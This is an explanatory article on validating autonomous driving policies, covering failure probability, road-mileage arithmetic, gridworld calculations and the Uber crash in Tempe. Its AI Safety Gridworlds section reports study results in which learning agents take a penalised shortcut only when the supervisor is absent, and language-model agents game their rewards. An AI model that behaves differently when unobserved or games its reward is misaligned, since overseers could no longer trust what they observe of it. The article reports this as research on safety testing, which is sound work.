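# Validating the safety of autonomous driving policies under uncertainty: simulation and gridworld benchmarks

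## What does it mean to validate a driving policy, and why is road testing not enough?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving. It includes sensors, perception software that interprets their signals, and a driving policy, which is the programmed or learned rule that turns what the vehicle perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Validating the system's safety means finding out whether it is safe enough within that domain. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes validation from verification, which is proof that a system meets its stated requirements. A car can meet every requirement and still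 be dangerous if the requirements omit something that happens on roads.

### One braking decision

A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. A camera records an image and a lidar, a laser range-finder, returns a cloud of points. The perception software reduces these to a short report that a stationary pedestrian is 40 metres ahead. The policy compares the distance with the car's speed and commands full braking. The car covers 7.5 metres in the half second before the brakes take effect. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², it then needs another 18.75 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration), so it stops almost 14 metres short of the pedestrian.

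Now suppose that the perception software recognises the pedestrian one second later. The car travels another 15 metres in that time, leaving 17.5 metres for a stop that needs 18.75, and hits the pedestrian at about 4 m/s. As before, the policy braked fully as soon as it received the report. But perception may not be solely at fault, since a policy designed for a detector that is sometimes late would have approached more slowly.

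*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) splits the risk this way, with separate failure rates for the policy after correct and timely detection, after delayed detection, and after perception failure. The rate after correct detection, which the experiments set between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand, dominated the safety of the whole system. That result depends on the chosen parameters, which made perception failures rare. An accident after a late detection requires both the delay and a policy failure, so if the detector were often late, the rate after delayed detection could matter more.

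### What counts as a failure

A tester first has to decide whether to test the policy alone, with artificial perception data as input, or together with its perception software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial automated truck in simulation. Instead of using real sensors, they gave the software the nearest vehicle's position with an error added.

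The specification is a precise statement of what the vehicle must always or never do. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Given a rule such as "at every moment of the run, the distance to the pedestrian is greater than zero", a computer can work out whether a run broke the rule and how close it came. In an introduction to the field, the Stanford AI Lab points to a richer specification, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that puts rules such as "don't rear-end anyone" into mathematical form. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties (a bad event never happens) from liveness properties (a good event eventually happens), because one recorded run is enough to refute a safety property. Both kinds matter for a car, since a car that never moves would avoid causing collisions but never reach its destination.

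A failure is any run that violates the specification, so the number of failures depends on how the specification is worded. In one batch of simulated runs, Warner and colleagues obtained nine collisions. They attributed five to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. Avoiding the other four would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of. The batch therefore has nine failures under a specification that forbids all collisions, and five under one that forbids only avoidable collisions.

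A disturbance is anything outside a system's control that can push it towards failure, such as a pedestrian's movement, a patch of ice or sensor noise. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats errors in the car's observations as the disturbance while the car crosses a four-way intersection with one other vehicle present. Warner and colleagues likewise shifted the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position at every time step. They drew the shift from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for each metre of distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

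### The three tasks of validation

Write $x$ for the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, $p(x)$ for its probability under the tester's model of the world, $f(x)$ for the resulting course of events, and $\psi$ for the specification. Corso and colleagues define three tasks:

- **Find a failure** (falsification): find any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$.
- **Find the most likely failure**: among all $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
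- **Estimate the failure probability**: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates } \psi\}\right]$, the share of runs that end in failure when the disturbances occur as often as the model has them occur.

Falsification needs no probabilities and is the easiest to satisfy, but the failures it finds can be implausible. A search may return a crash in which the perceived position of a truck jumps by thirty metres and back, which an engineer will reasonably dismiss. Asking for the most likely failure guards against this, but does not show how often the system fails. Suppose the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand others each have a probability of one in ten million. Together, the others are a hundred times as probable as the most likely one. Only the failure probability can be compared with a threshold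 of acceptable risk, but it also depends most on $p(x)$.

Most of this work treats the system as a black box, where the tester feeds in disturbances and watches the result without analyzing the code. Formal verification analyzes the system's internals and can prove that no failure exists, but it is hard to scale to large systems. Black-box testing leaves open how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when the search has found no failures, a question the Stanford AI Lab lists as unsolved.

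### Decisions with and without a clear view

The standard mathematical model of the braking decision is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the state could be the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, and whether anyone is on the crossing. The actions are to brake, hold speed or accelerate. Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, including the chance that a pedestrian steps out. A reward function assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to a needless stop. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

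In an MDP, the car knows the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it gets only a noisy observation of the state, and the model includes the probability $O(o \mid s')$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s'$. The car must therefore keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule.

Some invented numbers show what this changes. Let someone be on the crossing one time in ten. The detector reports a pedestrian who is there 90% of the time, and reports one who is not there 5% of the time. It now reports an empty crossing. The chance that someone is there all the same is

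$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%.$$

If a collision is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, driving on has an expected loss of about 2.3 needless stops, so the car should brake even though its detector found nobody. If the detector finds nobody a second time, the chance that a pedestrian is there drops to 0.12% and the expected loss to a quarter of a stop, so the car can drive on. But the second update assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If the detector misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat at night, it will miss the same coat again a tenth of a second later. The second reading then adds no information, and the car should still brake.

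Testers also use MDPs in which the agent is an adversary that chooses disturbances, with a reward that favours collisions. Several of the search methods for simulators use this approach.

### Chance and ignorance

Researchers throughout the field distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world or in the sensor, such as whether a pedestrian steps out or whether a raindrop scatters the laser pulse. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce.

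Perception error involves both randomness and limited knowledge. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians, which one it misses next is effectively random to the policy. But the 10% is an estimate. If it comes from 10 misses in 100 test images, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 misses in 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to between 9.4% and 10.6%. If all the images were taken in daylight, adding more daylight images won't establish the miss rate at night. The boundary between randomness and limited knowledge can also shift, because misses that look random in a log may turn out, once someone sorts them by clothing and hour, to come from a defect that better training data would fix.

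The truck study had to deal with both chance and ignorance. It represented chance as a random shift in the perceived vehicle's position. Warner and colleagues did not know the true distribution of a real sensor's errors, which is expensive to measure and specific to the hardware, so they treated their noise model as an upper bound. A sensor that meets the requirement would produce smaller errors, and the truck should then be at least as safe as in the simulation. This is sensible, but it leaves some ignorance in place. The noise model does not cover a vehicle that the perception software misses altogether, or an error that persists for the same reason from one moment to the next.

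Driving on public roads avoids this problem because disturbances occur there at their real frequencies, so nobody has to model them. This is the strongest argument for road testing. The next question is how much driving would be enough.

### The arithmetic of road miles

Let $r$ be the rate of failures per mile. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$, which for small $r$ is very nearly $e^{-rn}$. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$ has to drive so far that a system with rate $r$ would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

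$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same rule from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards from a vehicle's intended functions rather than from broken parts.

The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. For the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a required distance of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. This is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect record. They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it would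 have to drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists.

| What the fleet is to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
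| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, the last of these distances grows to 215 billion miles for deaths. The distances in the injury and crash columns are much shorter, which is why comparisons of real fleets so often use injury and crash rates. But these rates don't indicate how often a system has fatal crashes unless someone can show that a system with few minor crashes also has few fatal ones.

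The human fatality rate rose after 2013 but has since returned to about the same level. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, reports that the rate rose to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025. At 1.10, the calculation gives 272 million miles, almost exactly the earlier result. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of the year, which would mean 294 million miles. But the rate tends to be lower early in the year (2025 began at 1.05), so the full-year figure of 1.10 is still the better benchmark.

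The national average may also be the wrong benchmark for a given ODD. For 2025, NHTSA estimates 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. By the same calculation, the required distance is 526 million miles in Massachusetts and 188 million in New Mexico, and it would be different again for a robotaxi that drives only on slow city streets.

Three thousand cars at RAND's pace would cover 272 million miles in five months, but using more cars doesn't reduce the risk to people, because the total distance is the same. Over that distance, a system as dangerous as the average human driver would be expected to kill three people. One ten times as dangerous would be expected to kill someone about every 9 million miles. In a road test, people find out that a system is dangerous when it hurts someone, but Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof of safety before the public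 gets into the car.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula also assumes that $r$ stays the same for the whole distance, but $r$ describes one version of the system, and developers change their software often. Suppose RAND's fleet of 100 cars receives an update every month. Each version then drives about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. To pool the months, the developer must use knowledge of the software to argue that the versions are alike in every way that matters to safety, because the mileage cannot show this.

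Some updates, such as a new colour scheme for the passenger's screen, hardly affect safety. But a retrained pedestrian detector may be more accurate on average and still do worse in some situations that the old version handled well, and a small gain in average accuracy would hide the loss. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting probabilities measured on an earlier system to apply to its successor. One proposal is to run the new software on sensor recordings from older vehicles, but the developer then has to show that those recordings still give a valid estimate for the new system.

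Under the zero-failure rule, a system fails the test if a single hazardous event occurs before the end. Depending on the event's severity, the developer must then modify the system and start a new test. The developer can't simply extend the original test, because that would raise the chance that a bad system passes. A tester can decide in advance to tolerate one event, but this raises the required distance from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$, or 431 million miles at the 2025 death rate.

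### From gridworld to public road

Simulation removes the danger and much of the cost, but plain random simulation still needs many clean runs to show that failures are rare. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations of a vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions, whereas a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its runs. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.15% on the truck's failure probability per cut-in. If we assume a truck meets such a cut-in every ten miles, that bound still permits a collision every 6,700 miles. Lowering the bound to one collision per million miles would take 300,000 clean runs, or 164 days at the same speed. By contrast, a targeted search found collisions in the same scenario within a few hundred runs.

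Developers therefore use several kinds of test. The simplest is the gridworld, a small world of discrete cells in which a computer can list every state and calculate the failure probability exactly, though the world is invented. A driving simulator can run the real driving software through thousands of dangerous encounters, but its physics and sensor errors are only as good as their models. On a closed track, the vehicle, brakes and weather are real, but the pedestrian is a dummy and a crew can stage only so many encounters in a day. On public roads everything is real, but the dangerous events that matter most are rare. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing road mileage, including simulation, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

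## What can be calculated in a gridworld that cannot be calculated on a road?

The designer of a gridworld lays out its cells and chooses the probability of every move and sensor reading. Because all the states and probabilities are known, the failure probability of a driving policy can be calculated by solving a set of equations, rather than estimated from test runs. On a road, nobody can list all the states, and the probabilities of moving between them are unknown.

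The calculation uses dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) demonstrates it on a ten-by-ten grid. Two cells give rewards of 10 and 3, and two others carry penalties of 5 and 10. After the first sweep over the grid, only these four cells and the ones along the walls have a value other than zero. Each further sweep spreads the values one cell outwards, until cells on the far side of the grid have a positive value. The aim in this example is to find the best policy, so the calculation keeps the action with the highest value at every cell. Testing an existing policy is easier because the policy already determines the action at each cell.

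### Working backwards from the crash

Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. At the end of a run this is obvious: $V = 1$ in a failure state and $V = 0$ in a safe end state. In any other state, the car receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$, the policy $\pi$ turns it into an action $\pi(o)$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \pi(o))$. Averaging over the observations and the next states gives

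$$V(s) = \sum_{o} O(o \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(o))\, V(s').$$

If every move brings the run nearer to its end, the computer starts from the end states and works backwards, visiting each state once. If the car can come back to a state, for example by waiting, $V(s)$ depends partly on itself. The computer then solves all the equations together, or starts with zero everywhere except in the failure states and sweeps through the grid, updating the values until they stop changing.

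Control engineers call this kind of calculation stochastic reachability. It gives the probability of a failure, and *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber Physical Systems* contrasts it with analysis that shows only whether a failure can occur.

The same quantity appears in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual model, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping an expected cost below a bound. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, that expected cost equals $V$ only when costs are not discounted. The review's formula does discount them, multiplying a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at the hundredth step would count as 0.37 of a crash, so a bound on the discounted cost would understate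 the failure probability.

### A pedestrian three cells ahead

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car starts three cells from a pedestrian. At each step, the car detects the pedestrian with probability 0.9. If it does, it brakes, and braking works with probability 0.95 and ends the run safely. If detection or braking fails, the car advances one cell.

The car advances if it misses the pedestrian (0.1), or if it sees the pedestrian and the brakes fail (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045), which makes 0.145 per step. From one cell away, advancing means a collision:

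$$V(1) = 0.9\,(0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1) + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.145.$$

A car two cells away must first advance one cell, so $V(2) = 0.145 \times V(1) = 0.0210$. From three cells away, $V(3) = 0.145 \times V(2) = 0.00305$, or about one run in 328.

A world this small also lets us list every possible crash. Each of the three advances comes from either a miss or a brake failure, so there are eight crash sequences:

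| Events in the three steps | Sequences | Probability of each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three misses | 1 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Two misses, one brake failure | 3 | 0.00045 | 0.00135 |
| One miss, two brake failures | 3 | 0.00020 | 0.00061 |
| Three brake failures | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |

All three validation tasks therefore have known answers here. A falsification algorithm should return one of the eight sequences, a search for the most likely failure should return three misses, and an estimate of the failure probability should be near 0.00305. Two thirds of all crashes involve at least one brake failure, but an engineer who saw only the most likely crash might blame the detector alone.

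Changing one number and recalculating is just as easy. If a better detector halves the misses, from 10% to 5%, the failure probability falls to 0.00093. If instead the brakes never fail, it falls to 0.00100. In this world, halving the misses therefore reduces the failure probability slightly more than perfect brakes do. A tester using random runs would need nearly three million runs of each improved car to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

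### When the policy remembers something

The recursion above holds for a policy that reacts only to the current observation. Suppose instead that the car brakes only after seeing the pedestrian twice in a row, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The state "two cells away" is then not enough to predict what the car will do next, because that also depends on the previous reading. The same recursion works if it runs over pairs of distance and policy memory, where the memory records whether the car saw the pedestrian in the previous reading.

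| Cells to the pedestrian | $V$ if the last reading was a sighting | $V$ if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.231 |
| 3 | (cannot occur at the start) | 0.119 |

The car that waits for a second sighting before braking starts with no sightings, so its failure probability is 11.9%, 39 times that of the car that brakes at the first sighting. If it is one cell away and has had no earlier sighting, it is certain to crash because it cannot get a second sighting in time.

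One remembered bit doubles the number of states, which is harmless. But a policy that uses its whole history of yes-or-no readings has over a billion possible memories after 30 steps, and if a neural network's internal memory is made of continuous numbers, its possible memories cannot be listed. The state must also include anything in the world that affects several readings, such as a dark coat that a detector misses repeatedly, because the calculation treats the readings as independent once the state is given.

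### Reasons for starting this small

A validation algorithm is software, and it can be wrong. If a new estimator returns 0.002 for the three-cell world, its author can compare that figure with the exact value and see that the estimator is broken or needs more runs. The same figure from a driving simulator would look plausible, and the author would have no exact value to compare it with.

Gridworld runs are also quick to repeat. One simulated run in the truck study of Warner and colleagues took about 47 seconds, whereas a run of the three-cell world takes a tiny fraction of a second. This speed matters most for learned policies, because the same learning algorithm can produce a good policy or a bad one depending on the random numbers it starts from, and finding out how often each happens requires many training runs.

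Researchers can also enlarge a gridworld and measure how the running time of their method changes. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), a paper on software that learns a policy from demonstrations, timed each component of its tool on gridworlds of increasing size. It also tested the tool on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

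Finally, a gridworld lets the tester isolate one fault at a time. When a real car crashes, its perception, its policy, the road surface and another driver may all have contributed. In a gridworld, the tester can make the sensors perfect and the brakes reliable, and change only the factor under study.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known collection of this kind. It contains nine environments for reinforcement learning agents, none larger than ten by ten cells. The agent moves left, right, up or down for at most 100 steps and usually loses a point per step. In several environments it gains 50 points for reaching a goal.

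Each environment has a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees and which reflects what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call an environment a robustness problem when this score equals the reward, so the agent has the right goal but something makes it hard to achieve. They call it a specification problem when the two scores differ, because the reward omits something that matters. The performance function combines safety with success, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. A tester who wants a failure probability therefore has to count the failures separately.

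*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) uses a lava world to test distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. The agent never trains on the moved bridge, because practice on many versions would make the test far easier. The paper compares this to an agent that trained in sunshine and then has to cope with rain. The agent can succeed by looking where the lava is and steering around it, or by choosing, already in training, a path as far from the lava as possible.

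Rainbow and A2C, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, did neither. After a million training steps, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. The best possible score is around 40, and an agent that only bumps into a wall for all 100 steps scores −100. Some of the agents did that, and others ran straight into the lava.

The island environment tests safe exploration, which means staying safe while learning. The agent must reach a goal without entering the water, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water cell. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they entered the water more than 100 times while learning and ignored the distance signal, which neither could use as a constraint. A tester who examined only the finished policy would have missed these failures, each of which would be an accident for a car learning on public roads.

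In the absent supervisor environment, a supervisor is present in half of all runs. A short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if the supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to take the long way round every time. Both algorithms learned to take the short path whenever the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this specification problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

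These failures were no surprise, because nobody had designed Rainbow or A2C to solve these problems. Leike and colleagues offer their environments as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that is unsafe even here is unlikely to be safe in a complicated world where testing is much harder. They also say that a test suite can reveal a problem but never prove that there is none. The case for such checks is reasonable, but it concerns learning algorithms. A finished driving policy that expects lidar points cannot take a ten-by-ten grid as input, so the checks apply to the method that produced the policy. Separate evidence is needed to show that a finding about the method carries over to driving.

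Leike and colleagues trained each agent from 20 random starting points, then dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. This makes the learning curves cleaner, but it removes the runs of most interest to a safety tester.

### The same environments in 2026

Later benchmarks moved towards more realistic physics. Gu and colleagues list AI Safety Gridworlds beside Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move continuously. They note that such benchmarks tailor their cost functions to each task. AI Safety Gridworlds already had this limitation, because a performance function written for one lava lake does not define safety in other environments.

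The gridworlds themselves have also come back, as a test for language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models from 2025 the grids as text. They told each model which symbol it was and which moves it had, and did not mention the goal or the dangers. Over runs of at most 50 steps, the average scores were:

| Model | Lava world (best about 40) | Island (best about 45) |
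|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 45.5 |

The island is nearly solved, unlike the lava world. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini moved up into lava because it miscalculated its position as in line with the gap. It had correctly identified the lava as something to avoid, so the mistake is closer to a perception error than to a bad policy. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

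The absent supervisor gridworld shows another limit of scores. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 points of hidden performance, a gap of about 15 points, or half the 30-point penalty. An agent that crosses the penalty tile in every run would produce this gap, because the visible reward includes the penalty in only half of the runs. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent would produce the same gap, because it loses no visible reward but an average of 15 points of hidden performance. Telling a careless agent from one that responds to supervision therefore requires looking at the runs. Çağatan and Zhao report that their models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there.

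Qwen3-235B-Thinking behaved safely by accident in an environment with a tile that may shut the agent down. A safe agent should not try to avoid the shutdown, and the model scored 41.3 on hidden performance, about as high as possible. But its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up. A different symbol on the tile might have led to a different result.

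Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Scores in the lava world rose strongly at every size. On the island, though, most models learned to head for the water. Entering it ends the run, which incurs fewer one-point losses than a long, failed search for the goal. Only one of the largest model's training runs reached a near-perfect score. In the absent supervisor environment, a gap between reward and performance remained at every size, and neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer record of past moves removed it.

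Results like these are easy to obtain and diagnose because each world has few parts. But Çağatan and Zhao, like Leike and colleagues before them, measured their agents by running them. The exact recursion would also need the agent's probability of choosing each move in each state. These probabilities can be obtained for a small network without memory, but this is much harder for a language model whose input includes its last few moves.

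### Where exact calculation stops

A simple description of traffic on a grid uses four variables per vehicle: position along the road, position across it, speed and heading. With ten possible values for each variable, one vehicle has 10⁴ states. Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of states by 10,000, because each of its states can occur with every combination of the other vehicles' states. The table assumes a computer that updates a billion states per second and stores eight bytes for each.

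| Vehicles | States | One sweep | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds | 80 kilobytes |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds | 800 megabytes |
| 3 | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 8 terabytes |
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 116 days | 80,000 terabytes |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years | 800 million terabytes |

Ten values per variable is also coarse. It divides 100 metres of road into 10-metre cells, so a car that stops just short of a pedestrian and one that hits the pedestrian can end up in the same cell. Twenty values per variable would be better, but with five vehicles this multiplies the number of states by about a million. At any resolution, the result is exact only for the grid, which only approximates the road.

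Kochenderfer describes the same growth for yes-or-no variables, where $n$ of them give $2^n$ states, and several ways to limit it. One is to calculate values only at the corners of a coarse grid and interpolate between them, but in 20 dimensions each cell has $2^{20}$ corners, or about a million. A different interpolation scheme needs only 21 points but loses some accuracy. Kochenderfer's book also applies dynamic programming to collision avoidance between aircraft, where a handful of variables can describe an encounter between two aircraft in open sky, though they could not describe a city junction.

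Another option is to split the traffic scene into smaller problems. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) combine this scene decomposition with dynamic programming to find all the most relevant failures of an autonomous vehicle. If the car under test is one of the five vehicles, pairing it with each of the other four gives four problems of 10⁸ states each, which the computer in the table could sweep in less than half a second. But a crash that needs three vehicles, such as one in which a van swerves around a cyclist and forces the car into the next lane, does not appear in any single pair. The tester has to recover it when putting the pairs back together.

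*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) says that simulations are often either too simple for robust validation or too complex to compute. Its method gives up exactness and searches for failures approximately. A faster computer would not make the exact calculation possible, because the recursion also requires $T$, which nobody knows for human drivers and pedestrians. Testers can only fit a model to recorded behaviour and accept its errors.

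The sum over observations is even harder to compute than the sum over states. In the three-cell world it has two terms, because the car either sees the pedestrian or does not. A real car receives images, and even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible images, too many to list the probability of each one in each state. The recursion needs a much simpler observation than an image, such as a reported distance, along with the probability that the report is wrong.

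## How does a perception error become an unsafe action?

A driving policy works from a list of objects that the perception software compiles many times a second. Each entry usually has a class (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a position, a speed and a confidence score. The list can be wrong in several ways, and each kind of error tends to cause a different action.

| Perception error | Example | What the policy tends to do |
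|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A pedestrian is absent from the list | Keeps its speed |
| False object | A cloud of steam appears as a car | Brakes hard or swerves on a clear road |
| Wrong class | A person pushing a bicycle appears as a vehicle | Predicts the wrong path |
| Wrong position or speed | A pedestrian appears three metres too far away | Brakes too late |
| Late or flickering track | An object appears late, or vanishes and returns as a new one | Brakes late, or keeps changing its plan |

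The danger of a perception error depends on the policy. The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s, covers 7.5 metres before its brakes take effect and needs another 18.75 metres to stop. Suppose its policy brakes at the last safe moment, when the reported distance to the pedestrian is 26.25 metres. If the report is three metres too long, the car hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s. With the same error, a policy that brakes five metres earlier stops the car two metres short of the pedestrian.

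### Tempe, 18 March 2018

On that evening a test car with an automated driving system built by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, but the road was dry and lit. The official account is the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car did not miss her. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB reconstructed from the car's data what the software made of her after that:

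| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
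| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from the new class alone. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and it did not predict a collision with any of them until 1.5 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

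The lost time mattered more than the misclassifications. Based on the NTSB's table of speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the lidar first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was 22 metres away.

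Under a second design decision, when avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car hit her at about 17 m/s (39 mph). Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the hazard was detected, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut that to roughly 8 m/s.

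The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB linked her distraction to Uber's poor oversight and inadequate safety culture. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without such a collision would only support a collision rate below about one in 17,000 trips.

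The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking rule without the kind of error that had affected Uber's software.

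After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is a developer's claim about a case it already knew in detail. Both changes altered how the software responds to errors, whether or not the detector made fewer of them.

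### Scores that count frames

Developers usually score a detector one frame at a time. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) note that this ignores the relation between frames, and they cite the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of the harm that can result. They propose a formal language for requirements over time. One such requirement is that the software must assign a class to a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a recording from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, a detector violated this rule by labelling an object a cyclist and then, two frames later, a pedestrian. Uber's software would have violated it 4.2 seconds before the impact, when it reclassified an object it had been tracking for 1.4 seconds from "other" to "vehicle".

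The rule can be checked without knowing an object's true class, because if the label changes, at least one label was wrong. This makes the rule easy to apply to large logs. But a detector that labels a pedestrian as a vehicle throughout would pass.

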